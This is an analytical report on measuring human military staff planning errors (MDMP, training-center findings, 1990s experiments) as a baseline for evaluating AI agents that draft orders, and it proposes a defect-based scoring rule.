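# Human staff planning error rates as a baseline for judging agent reliability

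## Staff planning and the need for a human baseline

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and write orders for a commander. Staffs work with little sleep or time, against an enemy whose intentions they can only guess, and some of their plans contain mistakes. Armed forces have begun to try AI agents on parts of this work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools and its own earlier outputs. Agents make mistakes too, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

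That decision depends on what the agent is compared with. Suppose an agent drafts a hundred orders and ten contain a serious fault. The agent looks unacceptable next to a staff that never errs, better than a real staff that makes serious faults in twenty orders out of a hundred, and worse than one that makes them in two. These numbers are invented, and finding real ones is the hard part. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on a specified task under specified conditions, used for comparison. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the people, task and conditions.

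### What a staff produces

A chief of staff (in a brigade, the executive officer) runs the staff day to day. Under this officer, according to Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), coordinating staff officers each take charge of one or more broad fields, such as intelligence, operations or logistics. Specialists in artillery, engineering, law and other subjects join them. The commander makes the decisions, and one of the staff's main functions, in the words of the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023), is to help the commander make "timely and accurate decisions". (LSCO is large-scale combat operations, the Army's term for major war.)

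US Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step procedure that begins when they receive a mission and ends when they produce orders. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists the inputs and outputs of each step and includes planning considerations for crossing a river under fire. The table applies these to a small example in which a division orders one of its brigades to cross a river by dawn. A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission, worked out in enough detail to judge.

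| Step | What the staff produces | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | A planning timeline, the commander's initial guidance, a first warning order | Maps and intelligence reports on the river; notice to the battalions |
| 2. Mission analysis | Facts and assumptions, a problem statement, a mission statement, criteria for judging courses of action, a second warning order | Current and banks, likely enemy obstacles, the rafts and bridges needed, possible sites, an estimated crossing rate |
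| 3. Course-of-action development | A sketch and a written statement of each option | Sites, order of crossing and timeline for each option |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis (wargaming) | A matrix of who does what and when; a list of decision points | Replies to a failed raft, a rising river or an enemy attack on a site |
| 5. Course-of-action comparison | A decision matrix and a recommendation | How quickly each option lets the brigade shift rafts or reinforce the far bank |
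| 6. Course-of-action approval | The commander's choice and final guidance, a third warning order | Priorities for support; any request to the division for more engineers |
| 7. Orders production | The operation order, with its map overlay and annexes | Which units assault, which run the crossing, which pass through |

The brigade staff has little time to plan. Suppose the division's order arrives at noon, the crossing starts at midnight, and 360 vehicles must be on the far bank by 0600. Under the Army's rule, the commander leaves at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so the staff has at most four hours and must issue its order by 1600. A rule of thumb in the guide gives half of the staff's time to the first three steps, which is at most two hours here.

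Staff planning products build on one another, so an error in one can carry through to the rest. Suppose that during mission analysis the engineer officer estimates that each of two crossing sites can pass 30 vehicles an hour. That allows 360 vehicles to cross in six hours, which makes the mission look just feasible. The planners then use this rate to build the timeline of every option. In the wargame, where the staff plays each option against the enemy's likely replies, the rate determines how many friendly vehicles are on the far bank when the counterattack comes. It also affects the scores in the decision matrix and the battalions' arrival times in the order. If the true rate is 20, only 240 vehicles are across at dawn and the other 120 are queuing on the near bank in daylight, even though everyone after the engineer may have worked correctly. Comparing the options does not expose the mistake,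 because they all rest on the same estimate.

Other products depend on each other in the same way. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* describes the problem statement, the first estimate of risks and the criteria for judging options as nearly the same content in different formats. A danger that the staff overlooks in mission analysis is therefore likely to be missing from all three. The foreword to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, warns that early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on.

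Staffs also have chances to catch errors. The wargame should include the case in which a site takes longer than expected to open, which would probably draw attention to the crossing rate. Before the commander signs, the staff checks the whole order for gaps and contradictions, then compares it with the orders of the division and the neighboring brigades. Afterwards the battalion commanders brief the plan back, and the brigade rehearses it. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a rehearsal at Hohenfels, Germany, before a night attack on a town. The battalion's plan sent four companies down the same route. When the commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked for the order of march, which the staff had never set. The senior officers improvised one.

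The procedure is still current. The U.S. Army replaced the relevant chapters of an older manual with *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), and its *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) treats the MDMP as the primary planning process for a division. In that paper, planning continues after the first major order. One cell of the staff controls the current fight while another prepares the next one and a third plans beyond it. The division also issues daily fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change an earlier one. This continuous work gives a staff at war many chances to make errors.

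### Agents in staff work

An agent-run version of the MDMP would start from the division's order, the maps and the intelligence reports and produce the seven sets of products in turn, with officers checking at chosen points. Published trials are narrower. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes an exercise on November 12, 2025, at the Army's school for mid-career officers. Two groups of 16 officers planned a joint operation in the Indo-Pacific, then wargamed it with an agent built on Vantage, an Army software platform. Each turn, officers entered the friendly units' tasks and positions, the agent returned losses, new positions and fuel levels, and the officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check the result. They finished nine full turns in under three hours, compared with one or two turns for teams working by hand. The officers had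 to raise the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated missile salvos, and the agent flagged a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed. People who ran or took part in the exercise wrote the account, and it doesn't count the corrections, so it gives no error rate for the agent or the officers. It also mentions Air Force experiments with AI in wargames and a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory project that uses language models to generate and replay scenarios. AI models have improved a great deal since the exercise, so the corrections it required are a weak guide to how a current model would do.

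### Three yardsticks

An evaluator can judge an agent's plan against a faultless plan, the prescribed procedure, or what human staffs achieve. People switch between these standards without noticing, which can change the verdict.

A faultless plan is hard to define. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how to simulate soldiers and staffs, calls a plan valid if it specifies an allowable sequence of actions from the starting situation to the goal. An optimizing plan is a valid plan that also does best on some measure of value. Validity can often be checked, for example by calculating whether 360 vehicles can get through two sites in six hours. Whether another plan would have been better depends on what the enemy does, and there is no answer key for that. The battle's result is a poor substitute, because a sound plan can still meet a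 stronger enemy. The Army's 2026 division-planning paper instead judges a plan by whether it "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events". The faultless plan is therefore useful mainly as a standard for identifying particular faults, and is not evidence of how well any staff has actually planned.

The prescribed procedure is easier to check, because an examiner can look for each product on the list. But the U.S. Army's guide describes the MDMP as "a means to an end", and the commander's initial guidance may include instructions for abbreviating it. A staff can complete all seven steps with the wrong crossing rate, or omit or shorten steps and still issue a workable order. Whether such truncation counts as an error needs its own discussion. Software that writes fluently can produce every document on the list, so an agent's documents are weak evidence that it did any analysis.

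How well human staffs actually plan has to be measured, because the manuals can't show it. The National Research Council judged the manuals an adequate starting point for modeling planning by the book, but said that modeling real planners would take a serious effort to collect data on how they behave in combat. Actual staff performance is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to hand over the work, since a commander who turns the agent down gets the existing staff. Its weakness is that a bad enough staff makes any agent look good. Staffs also differ from day to day. In the first step of the MDMP the commander is supposed to assess the staff's experience, cohesiveness and "level of rest or stress", and a baseline that leaves those out does not describe any particular staff. An agent that beats the baseline may still be too unreliable for the mission. Evaluators also still need the marking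 key to grade both the humans and the agent.

### Errors, defects and rates

In this report, an error is something a planner does or leaves out that a competent reviewer with the same information at the same time would have corrected. A plan may therefore fail without anyone having made an error, for example if a river rises overnight despite a reasonable forecast. A defect is a fault in a finished plan or order, whatever procedure produced it. If the engineer's crossing rate is wrong and somebody fixes it in the wargame, the staff has made an error but the order has no defect. The missing order of march at Hohenfels was a defect because it was still missing from the plan when the battalion came to rehearse. Defects can also come from outside the staff, as when a division overstates the number of rafts and causes a careful brigade staff to issue a faulty order.

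Recovery is the detection and correction of an error before it does harm. It happened at Hohenfels, where an officer who would have had to help carry out the plan caught the omission. Recovery complicates the comparison between people and machines. If an agent's drafts go through the same rehearsals, those rehearsals will catch some of its defects too, so a fair test has to treat recovery the same way for both.

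An error rate is a fraction:

error rate = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities for error

An error count means almost nothing without the number of opportunities for error. Twelve orders without a timeline would be alarming out of fifteen and reassuring out of three hundred. The choice of what to count as an opportunity matters as much as the count. Suppose the brigade's order contains 60 checkable statements of who, where and when, and a reviewer finds three faults, each from a different planning step. The error rate is 5 percent per statement (3 of 60) but 43 percent per step (3 of 7). If any one of the faults makes the plan unsatisfactory, the failure rate per plan is 100 percent (1 of 1). Here, "per-step error rate" means the chance that one planning step adds a fault that nobody corrects, and "plan failure rate" means the share of whole plans judged unsatisfactory.

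Dividing errors by the amount of work done matters more with agents, because they do more in the same time. In the Staff College exercise, the groups with the agent played nine turns while other teams played one or two. If every group had made exactly one mistake per turn, those with the agent would have made nine mistakes and the others at most two, despite having the same error rate.

### Where the evidence comes from

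Much of the recent evidence comes from combat training centers, the US Army sites and programs where units fight a simulated enemy while observers record what they do. These observers, whom the Army calls observer coach/trainers, are experienced officers or sergeants who also coach the unit. Pitts was working as one at Hohenfels. Division and corps staffs train mostly with the Mission Command Training Program, formerly the Battle Command Training Program, which travels to them. In its Warfighter exercises, real staffs write real orders and a computer simulates the fighting. The program can run up to five ten-day exercises a year, according to the foreword to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025). It ran four in fiscal year 2024, and *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026) draws on five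 from the following year. The number of exercises is small, but each one contains many orders.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, publishes the observations. According to the U.S. Army's *FY 23 Mission Command Training in Large-Scale Combat Operation, Key Observations* (2024), field-grade observers (majors to colonels) recorded, analyzed and refined those in the 2023 edition. These observers know what a good order looks like, and they watched the staffs at work. But they write to help the next unit train, so they have little reason to count the orders without errors.

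Controlled studies are the other main source, and many of them come from the Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences, whose field unit at Fort Leavenworth studied staffs in laboratories, classrooms and exercises. Fallesen, Lussier and Michel (1992) drew on that work in *Tactical Command and Control Process* to write a new description of command and control for the Staff College. In an experiment, the researcher sets the problem and knows how many chances to err each participant had, which gives the denominator for an error rate. Training reports tend to lack that number. However, much of the numerical evidence on staffs dates from 1973 to 1993, before staffs had today's digital systems. According to the foreword of *Tactical Command and Control Process*, units in earlier command post exercises had tried to win at maneuver and paid little attention to their own staff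 procedures. Only with the National Training Center and the Battle Command Training Program were they "graded" on command and control as well. The report lists active error checking among the requirements for a working staff, so a human baseline taken from planners who had no chance to check one another's work would understate what a staff can do.

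## Deciding whether a shortened procedure counts as an error

Staffs usually shorten the planning procedure, so an evaluator who counts every skipped step as an error will judge nearly all human planning faulty, regardless of the orders it produced. Almost any agent would then beat the human baseline. If the evaluator ignores skipped steps, a staff that left out its wargame and got lucky scores the same as one that conducted one. How to count skipped steps depends on how often staffs skip them and whether doing so makes plans worse.

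### How often staffs truncate

Most of the available numbers come from *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993), which gathered them from studies dated 1973 to 1993. Staffs then used the estimate of the situation. Like the MDMP that replaced it, this process called for staffs to develop several courses of action, wargame each one and compare the results. In 1990 an observer followed one battalion through three missions at the National Training Center in California, using a form to record each part of the estimate. The staff never followed the process or produced a standard estimate. One person did most of the planning for each course of action. The staff considered two options in each of the first two missions and one in the last, and each time only one option was feasible.

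A 1991 exercise at the Army's staff college had a similar result. Students played the headquarters of a corps, three divisions and a brigade, and Fallesen and a colleague, who watched them plan, never saw a full estimate. The students had no common way of shortening it, so they dropped steps that were convenient to drop or too hard to do. Several times they went from a rough concept to a detailed timetable with little or no wargaming. The college itself published the training text on the estimate, so ignorance of the steps is a weak explanation for the omissions. In a division exercise the same year, the staff considered one course of action in three of seven planning cycles and two in the other four.

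Officers who had been to war reported much the same. Halpin and Keene collected 2,463 usable questionnaires from commanders and staff who served in the 1991 Gulf War. Only 6 percent said they did not abbreviate the estimate, and some of those explained that they had stopped using it once the fighting began. Yet 84 percent of those who answered the question (1,396 of 1,667) called the process adequate. Fallesen doubts that this settles much, because the units had an unusual amount of time and plenty of staff to plan the first attack, and some respondents seem to have overlooked their own departures from the procedure. One battalion commander had built the plan himself with part of his staff and wargamed a single course of action. The 84 percent figure shows that officers were content with the procedure as a starting point, but it is weak evidence of whether they carried it out.

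Lussier and Litavec interviewed 48 battalion and squadron commanders who had returned from the Gulf or from a training center. Almost all found the procedure too cumbersome when time was short. It had worked during the build-up, but after the ground war started most commanders dropped it, along with full operation orders, and relied on a statement of their intent and fragmentary orders. They also invented their own shortcuts. One gave his staff a single course of action and asked them to accept, reject or change it. Another eliminated the separate staff estimates and told his officers to look only for "stoppers", meaning anything that would make the plan fail. The commanders complained that the Army offered little help in deciding what to cut.

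Accounts from the past decade describe the same habits but don't measure how often they occur. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T*, King (2018) describes watching 34 majors and other field-grade officers lead their staffs through the MDMP at the National Training Center. Staffs began well and usually briefed the commander properly at the approval step. In between, the operations officer tended to start drawing the friendly plan during mission analysis, before the staff had worked out what the enemy might do. Staffs often skipped the comparison of options, frequently because they had developed only one, and King attributes this to exhaustion as often as to lack of time. Kay, Cosmos and colleagues, who planned for the 3rd Infantry Division, found quick, informal huddles invaluable when problems emerged during a fight (*Lessons from Large Scale Combat Operations, Part III*, 2023).

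### Two views of a skipped step

When instructors of a course for new battalion commanders heard the complaints that Lussier and Litavec had collected, they replied that staffs should perform every step, but faster. Fallesen answers convincingly that if a staff can do every step faster without losing accuracy, it should always do so and give the time saved to its subordinates. If it can't, going faster is also a kind of truncation, and one that is harder to notice.

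Marr (2001), in *The Military Decision Making Process*, makes a better case for the full procedure. He accepts that commanders in contact with the enemy decide by intuition because they have no time to do otherwise. But the plan limits what they can decide. A commander who chooses to cross the river at the northern site has also chosen which reserves can reach the far bank and which questions he will face if the enemy counterattacks. Careful analysis beforehand prepares him for those questions, and a formal method helps counter the biases that hurried people are prone to. Marr argues from doctrine and psychology and ran no experiment. If he is right, though, a staff can skip the analysis, issue an order that a reviewer finds no fault with, and still leave its commander unprepared.

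The opposing view comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied fireground commanders and nurses monitoring very premature infants. He found that they rarely compared options, and he called what they did instead recognition-primed decision making. The decision maker recognizes a familiar type of situation and recalls a response that suits it. If there is time, he imagines carrying the response out and looks for the point at which it would fail. He repairs it if he can, considers another response only if he can't, and acts on the first one that is good enough. An engineer who has run many crossings might find the flaw that matters without scoring two sites against each other. He pictures the first rafts landing at the northern site, realizes that the exit road is too soft for tanks, and moves the tanks to the southern site.

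*A Knowledge Elicitation Study of Military Planning* (Thordsen, Galushka and colleagues, 1990) looked for this pattern among Army planners at three exercises. The most detailed results come from a battalion exercise at Fort Hood, Texas, where the researchers analyzed five hours of planning for the choice and placement of obstacles. In 26 of 27 decisions, the planners considered options one at a time, taking up an alternative when the previous idea proved unworkable.

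That figure describes what planners do but isn't evidence that they did it well. The same five hours included a lot of poor practice. The planners changed topic about every five minutes, and nearly a third of the changes followed a remark unrelated to the topic under discussion. They actively sought only 31 percent of the 164 items of information they handled. They said repeatedly that they needed more intelligence about the enemy but never used the intelligence officer. All 27 decisions also came from one group working on one problem. They concerned parts of a plan, while the doctrine about comparing options mainly concerns the choice of the whole plan. The National Research Council repeated the judgment that planning a single option is not necessarily bad, but it relied on Fallesen's review and added no separate evidence.

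The two camps mostly agree about how staffs behave but disagree about whether comparing options produces better plans, a question researchers can test.

### What the experiments tested

Lussier (1992) ran the largest test, reported in *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups*. The participants were Army captains on a nine-week staff course that taught them to list several options, score each against weighted criteria and pick the best. In the exercise, called VARWARS, each group had a fixed budget to buy and maintain training devices, place them around the country, hire people to run them and divide the training among Army units. The exercise had no enemy, and a computer scored the finished plan. Three teams in each group worked on different parts of the problem, so one team's mistake could ruin the whole group's result.

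In Lussier's first experiment, 73 groups had about five hours each, and some included a "process monitor" with written instructions to enforce the method taught in the course. In the second, 33 groups used what he called the Early Decision method. They had 90 minutes to sketch three options and recommend one, then spent two hours working out its details and about half an hour looking for errors.

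| Instructions | Groups | Groups that identified two or more options | Average score | Plans that delivered no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about method | 19 | 1 | 345 | 2 |
| Reminder of the prescribed steps | 16 | 8 | 296 | 2 |
| Reminder and detailed advice on following the steps | 19 | 7 (of 18 with records) | 320 | 2 |
| Reminder, advice and ready-made options and criteria | 19 | 12 | 275 | 6 |
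| Early Decision | 33 | 33 (required) | 434 | 0 |

Groups pressed to compare options were more likely to do so but didn't score higher. The differences among the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance. Within the fourth row, groups that identified several options averaged 346, against 154 for those that didn't. This gap is not strong evidence for the prescribed method, because whether a group identified several options depended on the group itself. A group that received ready-made options and still failed to put forward two was probably struggling for other reasons, and the groups without any instructions scored 345 while hardly comparing anything.

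The Early Decision groups did better than the groups in every other row, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance. Complete failures fell from 16.4 percent of plans to none. These groups still sketched three options, so the result does not prove that planners need only one, but they spent less time choosing. Groups in the first experiment that compared options took four hours on average to settle on one, which left them very little time to work out the details. The Early Decision groups also had a fixed period for finding their own errors, which the others did not. Lussier did not test that period separately, so it may account for part of the gain, and perhaps for much of the drop in failures.

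In an earlier set of VARWARS experiments, Lussier, Solick and Keene compared 11 groups of arriving students with 11 groups about to graduate, and the graduates did worse. Lussier gives the averages as 465 for groups tested on arrival and 356 for groups tested on day 40. This looks worse for the taught method, but the graduates hadn't used it either. Only one group proposed more than one adequate alternative, and it never finished analyzing them. Lussier could not tell whether the graduates had been hampered by half-applying a method that did not fit, or were simply tired, or had lost motivation. On day 30, groups of strangers averaged 410 and groups of classmates 285. That 125-point gap is as large as the gap between the Early Decision groups and the average of everyone in the first experiment. Group composition therefore mattered about as much as the method used, which makes it hard to set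 a single human baseline.

In *Influence of Uncertainty and Time Stress on Decision Making* (Leddo, Chinnis and colleagues, 1993), thirteen lieutenant colonels from the staff college each analyzed three courses of action for a mechanized division and recommended one. Seven had 45 minutes and six had no time limit. According to Fallesen, the officers without a limit performed better, in that they consulted more sources, spent more of their time on information that would reduce the uncertainty, and used more methods of analysis. These measures cover only how the officers worked, and the groups were tiny. Every officer also had the same three options, so the study can't show whether a hurried planner should divide 45 minutes among three options or spend them all on one. Outside an experiment, if the brigade staff spends another hour planning the river crossing, its battalions lose an hour of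 preparation.

The tactical evidence is mixed. In a 1992 course-of-action experiment, pairs of officers who had to follow the prescribed steps justified their choices better than pairs who could work as they liked.

The results of VARWARS, an exercise about buying training devices, may not apply to fighting a battle. Klein and a colleague had listed ten features of the situations in which people decide naturalistically, including time stress, high stakes, changing conditions and experienced decision makers. Lussier points out that VARWARS had only one of the ten, the presence of several people. His captains were beginners at the task, so the experiment didn't test whether experts do well by recognition, and it can't show that a battalion commander is right to plan from experience.

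The result should carry over to problems with the structure Lussier describes. Deciding early helps when several solutions would work, when options are hard to tell apart, and when small mistakes in the details do a lot of damage. The river crossing often meets these conditions. If both sites are usable, a wrong crossing rate will hurt the brigade more than picking the slightly worse site. Lussier would look at more options when many of them seem attractive but hide a fatal flaw, such as an undetected enemy battery covering one of the sites. He also thought that beginners would gain more from extended comparison than experts would, which seems inconsistent with the success of his own beginners.

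Although settling early on one's own plan leaves time to improve it, committing early to a guess about the enemy seems to make people worse at noticing that the guess is wrong. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner gave 21 soldiers at the Army's intelligence school a developing situation and asked them to predict the enemy's main approach. The soldiers were highly confident whichever approach they picked first, and they tended to grow more confident as reports arrived. They gave more weight to reports that agreed with their prediction, and treated contrary ones as neutral or even as deception. VARWARS involves no such guess about the enemy, so while it gives some reason to spend less time comparing options, it gives no reason to skip the wargame, the step where someone is supposed to argue for the enemy.

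### Harmless and harmful omissions

The harm from skipping a planning step depends on which faults the step would have caught. Officers joke that the three options doctrine asks for are the "best", the "look-alike" and the "throw-away". Preparing a throw-away option catches no faults. If the brigade adds a site with banks too steep for its vehicles just to give the commander three to look at, the staff uses part of its two hours without learning anything about the site it means to use. Filling in a decision matrix after the choice has been made catches nothing either. Skipping these steps does little harm, and may help if the staff uses the time to work on details.

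Deliberately cutting paperwork can be sensible when the staff keeps the steps at which somebody could notice a mistake. *The Top 10 Things I Learned as a Battalion Operations Officer* (Downey, 2021) describes a rotation at the National Training Center in which Downey's battalion tried to produce only what its companies needed to fight: map graphics, controls on direct and artillery fire, an execution matrix and a check of conditions before the mission. The check began as a vague phrase about conditions being "set" and grew into a list of go/no-go questions, which the companies answered by radio. The battalion also produced an order and held a rehearsal for every battle.

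Shortening the wargame is different. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *How to Master Wargaming* (2019) opens with a story about a battalion attack. The executive officer wanted to get the order out sooner, so the staff wargamed the fight at the objective and left out the movement toward it. They assumed the lead company could move quickly to its firing position, but the enemy was waiting in front of the obstacle. Tank fire disabled two of the company's tanks and destroyed an infantry fighting vehicle, the battalion had to divert artillery to help, and the smoke meant to hide the main attack built up about 40 minutes late. The battalion took the objective with heavy losses. The story is a teaching device and can't show how often this happens. In the story, the staff did hold a wargame, so an examiner with a checklist would have marked that step complete. King describes real wargames of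 the same kind, in which the operations officer overpowers the intelligence officer and declares victory, or the intelligence officer lets him win.

Missing contingency plans also did visible damage. Students in the staff college exercise gave very little thought to how their plans could go wrong, and Fallesen blames the lack of contingency planning for the frequent changes they then had to make. The staff in the 1991 division exercise wrote no contingencies into its plans, and the enemy twice forced the division from attack onto the defensive. The division also underestimated the enemy and received late reports, so the missing contingencies were only one of several causes.

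Unchecked assumptions are easy to overlook because staffs do talk about them. Officers in the staff college exercise sometimes asked aloud whether an assumption was true, but then nobody went to find out or planned for the case in which it was false. In the river crossing, someone might question the rate of 30 vehicles an hour and the others agree that it is a fair question, yet the number stays in the timetable. The staff could check the rate by sending engineers to measure the banks, or allow for a lower one by making a plan that still works at 20 vehicles an hour.

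The evidence that these omissions cause failure is weaker than the stories suggest. The observer who followed the battalion in 1990 concluded that it produced poor plans because it didn't follow the process, and that the plans failed very early. But that staff left out almost everything, so nobody can tell which omission mattered, and a weak staff may both skip steps and plan badly. Carter, Lockhart and Patton found no significant correlation between staff processes and battle outcome in five battalion exercises in the 1980s. In the 1970s, Olmstead and colleagues found that how often a staff carried out its procedures did not predict its success, but how well it did so was a strong predictor, with a correlation of 0.71 in their later study.

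### A scoring rule

These findings suggest that evaluators comparing staffs with agents should score the finished order for defects, log omitted steps separately, and give an agent no credit merely for completing every step.

Reviewers should judge the order first because it is what the battalions receive. Evaluators easily lose sight of this. The Marine Corps Association's *Career-level schools* complains that instructors at a Marine school for captains graded the detail in students' staff work and paid little attention to their tactical decisions. A reviewer should read each order without knowing who or what wrote it, and mark its defects. Some omissions will show up as defects, such as the lack of a plan for a failed raft when a competent officer would have insisted on one. An unverified assumption presented as fact is also a defect. A missing third option does not show in the order, so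 it does not count as one.

The log records what the staff or agent left out, whether someone decided to leave it out, and whether another check did the same job. It should describe what a step covered, since "wargame held" would have hidden the mistake in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's story. Four invented river crossings show how the two records work together:

| Plan | Defects in the order | Omission log |
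|---|---|---|
| A staff considers one site, wargames it fully and issues a sound order | 0 | Other options; comparison |
| A staff skips the wargame, and its crossing rate happens to be right | 0 | Wargame |
| A staff wargames only the fight on the far bank, and its order has no plan for a failed raft | 1 | Wargame of the crossing itself |
| An agent completes every step but uses 30 vehicles an hour, although the engineers' report supports 20 | 1 | None |

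Scoring for completeness would rank the agent above the staff in the first row, even though that staff wrote the better order. The staff in the second row was lucky, which is not visible in its score for this one order but would be visible in the log over many orders. If orders written without a wargame contain more defects than orders written with one, the omission is probably harmful, although staffs that skip the wargame may also have the least time, which could itself cause defects. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty with an agent by running it on the same problem many times, with and without the wargame. This is not possible with a human staff, because the staff would remember the problem.

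Marr's objection still needs an answer, since an order without errors may leave a commander unready for what follows. The evaluator can test for this by announcing, once the order is finished, that a raft has sunk or that the enemy has appeared at the northern site, and then scoring the resulting fragmentary order in the same way. A staff that skipped the analysis and is unprepared should do worse on this second order.

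Three worked-out options from a tired staff are at least evidence of some hours of thought, but an agent can write them in minutes. According to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, the US government invited proposals in 2024 for software to automate the development of courses of action for battalions. An evaluator can test whether an agent's wargame contributes anything to the plan by putting a wrong crossing rate in the engineers' report, including measurements that contradict it a few pages later, and checking whether the wrong rate still appears in the order.

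## Reading defect rates from training-center reports

An evaluator who scores an agent's orders for defects needs to know how many defects human staffs leave in theirs. The closest public data are percentages from 1992. Analysts at the Center for Army Lessons Learned reviewed the records of 20 Warfighter exercises for divisions and corps and calculated how often the staffs had fallen short. Fallesen reprinted the results as an appendix to his review, beside a similar list for brigades and smaller units. Taken at face value, the division and corps results show that 64 percent of the plans were unsatisfactory and 78 percent of the orders were technically incorrect.

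Those staffs planned with the estimate of the situation more than thirty years ago, so the figures should not be quoted as today's rates. They are still worth reading closely because someone looking for a human error rate is likely to find them, and because the leading findings in the program's recent reports don't include percentages.

### What the 1992 percentages count

The table lists the items related to planning. The close fight is the battle between a division's forward brigades and the enemy in front of them. Parallel planning means subordinate units start their own plans while the headquarters above them is still working on its order.

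| Level | Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division and corps | Plans that were unsatisfactory | 64% | Plans |
| Division and corps | Orders that were technically incorrect | 78% | Orders |
| Division and corps | Did not issue correct fragmentary orders | 73% | Units |
| Division and corps | Wrongly predicted the outcome of the close fight | 75% | Units |
| Division and corps | Developed no concepts for future operations | 73% | Units |
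| Division and corps | Did not use their analysis of terrain and enemy for contingency plans | 53% | Units |
| Division and corps | Did not develop viable plans "nor conduct parallel planning" | 76% | Staffs |
| Brigade and below | Fire support plans that did not support the maneuver plan | 70% | Plans |
| Brigade and below | Reconnaissance plans that were uncoordinated, unmanaged and unfocused | 73% | Plans |
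| Brigade and below | Fire support missions without a clear understanding of the commander's intent | 68% | Missions |
| Brigade and below | Held no thorough fire support rehearsal | 79% | Task forces |

A staff's failure rate can depend on whether researchers count whole plans or plan elements, such as missions, boundaries and schedules. In the 1991 division exercise, Fallesen reports, 19 of 32 elements (59 percent) stayed in force for as long as the staff had intended. Of the whole plans that the division carried out, 10 percent lasted as long as intended. The same staff therefore had a failure rate of 41 percent counted by element and 90 percent counted by plan.

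The fragmentary-order figure of 73 percent counts units, and each unit issued many orders, so it can't be converted to an error rate per order. If every unit issued ten orders and the analysts marked down any unit that got at least one wrong, then random faults in about 12 percent of orders would be enough to produce their result, because 1 − (1 − 0.123)^10 ≈ 0.73. If they marked down only units that got most of their ten orders wrong, then more than 36 percent of all orders were faulty (half of 73 percent). The analysts did not record which rule they used, so an evaluator could defend either number as the human baseline per order, although the second is three times the first.

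The figure for technically incorrect orders at least counts orders, but the analysts did not define "technically incorrect." The term might cover both a misnumbered annex and a wrong map coordinate for the northern crossing site, though only the wrong coordinate would send the rafts to the wrong place.

The analysts most likely had usable observations on a different number of units for each item, so a figure of 73 percent could be 8 units out of 11, 11 out of 15, or 16 out of 22. If they had scored 20 units once each on every item, all the percentages would be multiples of five, but only one of the eight figures in the division and corps list is, the 75. An exercise can involve several headquarters, so there may have been more than 20 units. But a single group would need more than 50 units to yield both 75 and 76 percent, since with 50 the possible results are two points apart.

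With samples this small, the observed defect rate can differ widely from the underlying rate by chance. If observers judged 20 plans and found 13 unsatisfactory, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 41 to 85 percent. That interval accounts only for chance in which plans they saw and assumes they judged every plan correctly.

The 76 percent item combines two failures in one sentence, and Fallesen reports each one separately with the same figure. In one chapter, he writes that 76 percent of staffs did not conduct parallel planning, and he credits the figure to the list for brigades and below, where it does not appear. In another, he writes that 76 percent did not develop viable plans, which is hard to reconcile with the list's figure of only 64 percent of plans being unsatisfactory. The two figures fit together better if the analysts counted staffs that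 failed in either respect, in which case some of the 76 percent had good plans but shared them with subordinates too late. Different denominators could also explain the gap. Either way, the item can't be used as a rate of bad plans.

Fallesen's text differs from the appendix elsewhere too. It gives the share of units that planned no follow-on operations as 75 percent, where the appendix has 73, and it reports "64 percent of unit plans" as 64 percent of units. The errors are small, but an author who cites the review instead of its appendix will repeat them. Fallesen warned that his review gave no solid indication of the "magnitude or frequency" of the problems, though he was sure they were not rare.

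A wrong prediction of the close fight is not necessarily an error, since a competent reviewer with the same intelligence might have made it too. The figure shows that staffs forecast battles badly, so an evaluator could use it to judge an agent that forecasts battles, but not one that writes orders.

The brigade figures need similar care. The analysts noted that when artillery units fired without understanding the commander's intent, the commander's statement of it may have been unclear, so the fault may lie with someone other than the fire support planners. Another item is measured in casualties, 21 percent of whom died of their wounds because of faulty evacuation plans. A single bad plan in one bloody battle could account for much of that figure. Only 10 of the 23 items on the list have percentages.

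The review's chapter on plan quality has better-documented figures. Researchers from the Army Research Institute measured the share of plan elements that stayed unchanged for their intended period in six divisions. The average was 72 percent, and the divisions ranged from 40 to 98 percent. This is not an error rate either, because an element can change for good reasons. Still, a range that wide suggests that the human baseline for division planning depends heavily on which division the evaluator picks.

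### The record since 2023

The Mission Command Training Program's recent reports describe division and corps staffs working under present-day doctrine. The most prominent problem in these reports is an incomplete operational framework. The framework divides the battlefield into deep, close and rear areas, with boundaries that determine which unit is responsible for which ground. The U.S. Army's fiscal 2023 report describes units that did not consistently draw forward boundaries for their subordinates and had no system for adjusting the framework once the fighting began. In one exercise, two divisions could have converged on each other from opposite directions because of the missing boundaries. In another, a corps staff working with an unclear framework struggled to locate the enemy's long-range artillery. The divisions could not wear that artillery down, and aviation battalions sent on high-risk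 missions suffered heavy losses. A year later, the Center for Army Lessons Learned still listed the framework among the leading obstacles to success.

These count as defects because a reviewer can see on the map overlay that a boundary is missing. Other recurring faults are harder to identify from a document, such as the "under-developed branch plans" listed in the 2024 report. A branch is an option prepared in advance for a foreseeable turn of events. A likely cause, described in the 2023 report, is that staffs fill the cell that controls the current fight and leave the cells that plan ahead without a dedicated planner from each field, so the people who should be working out what to do if the crossing stalls are helping to run it.

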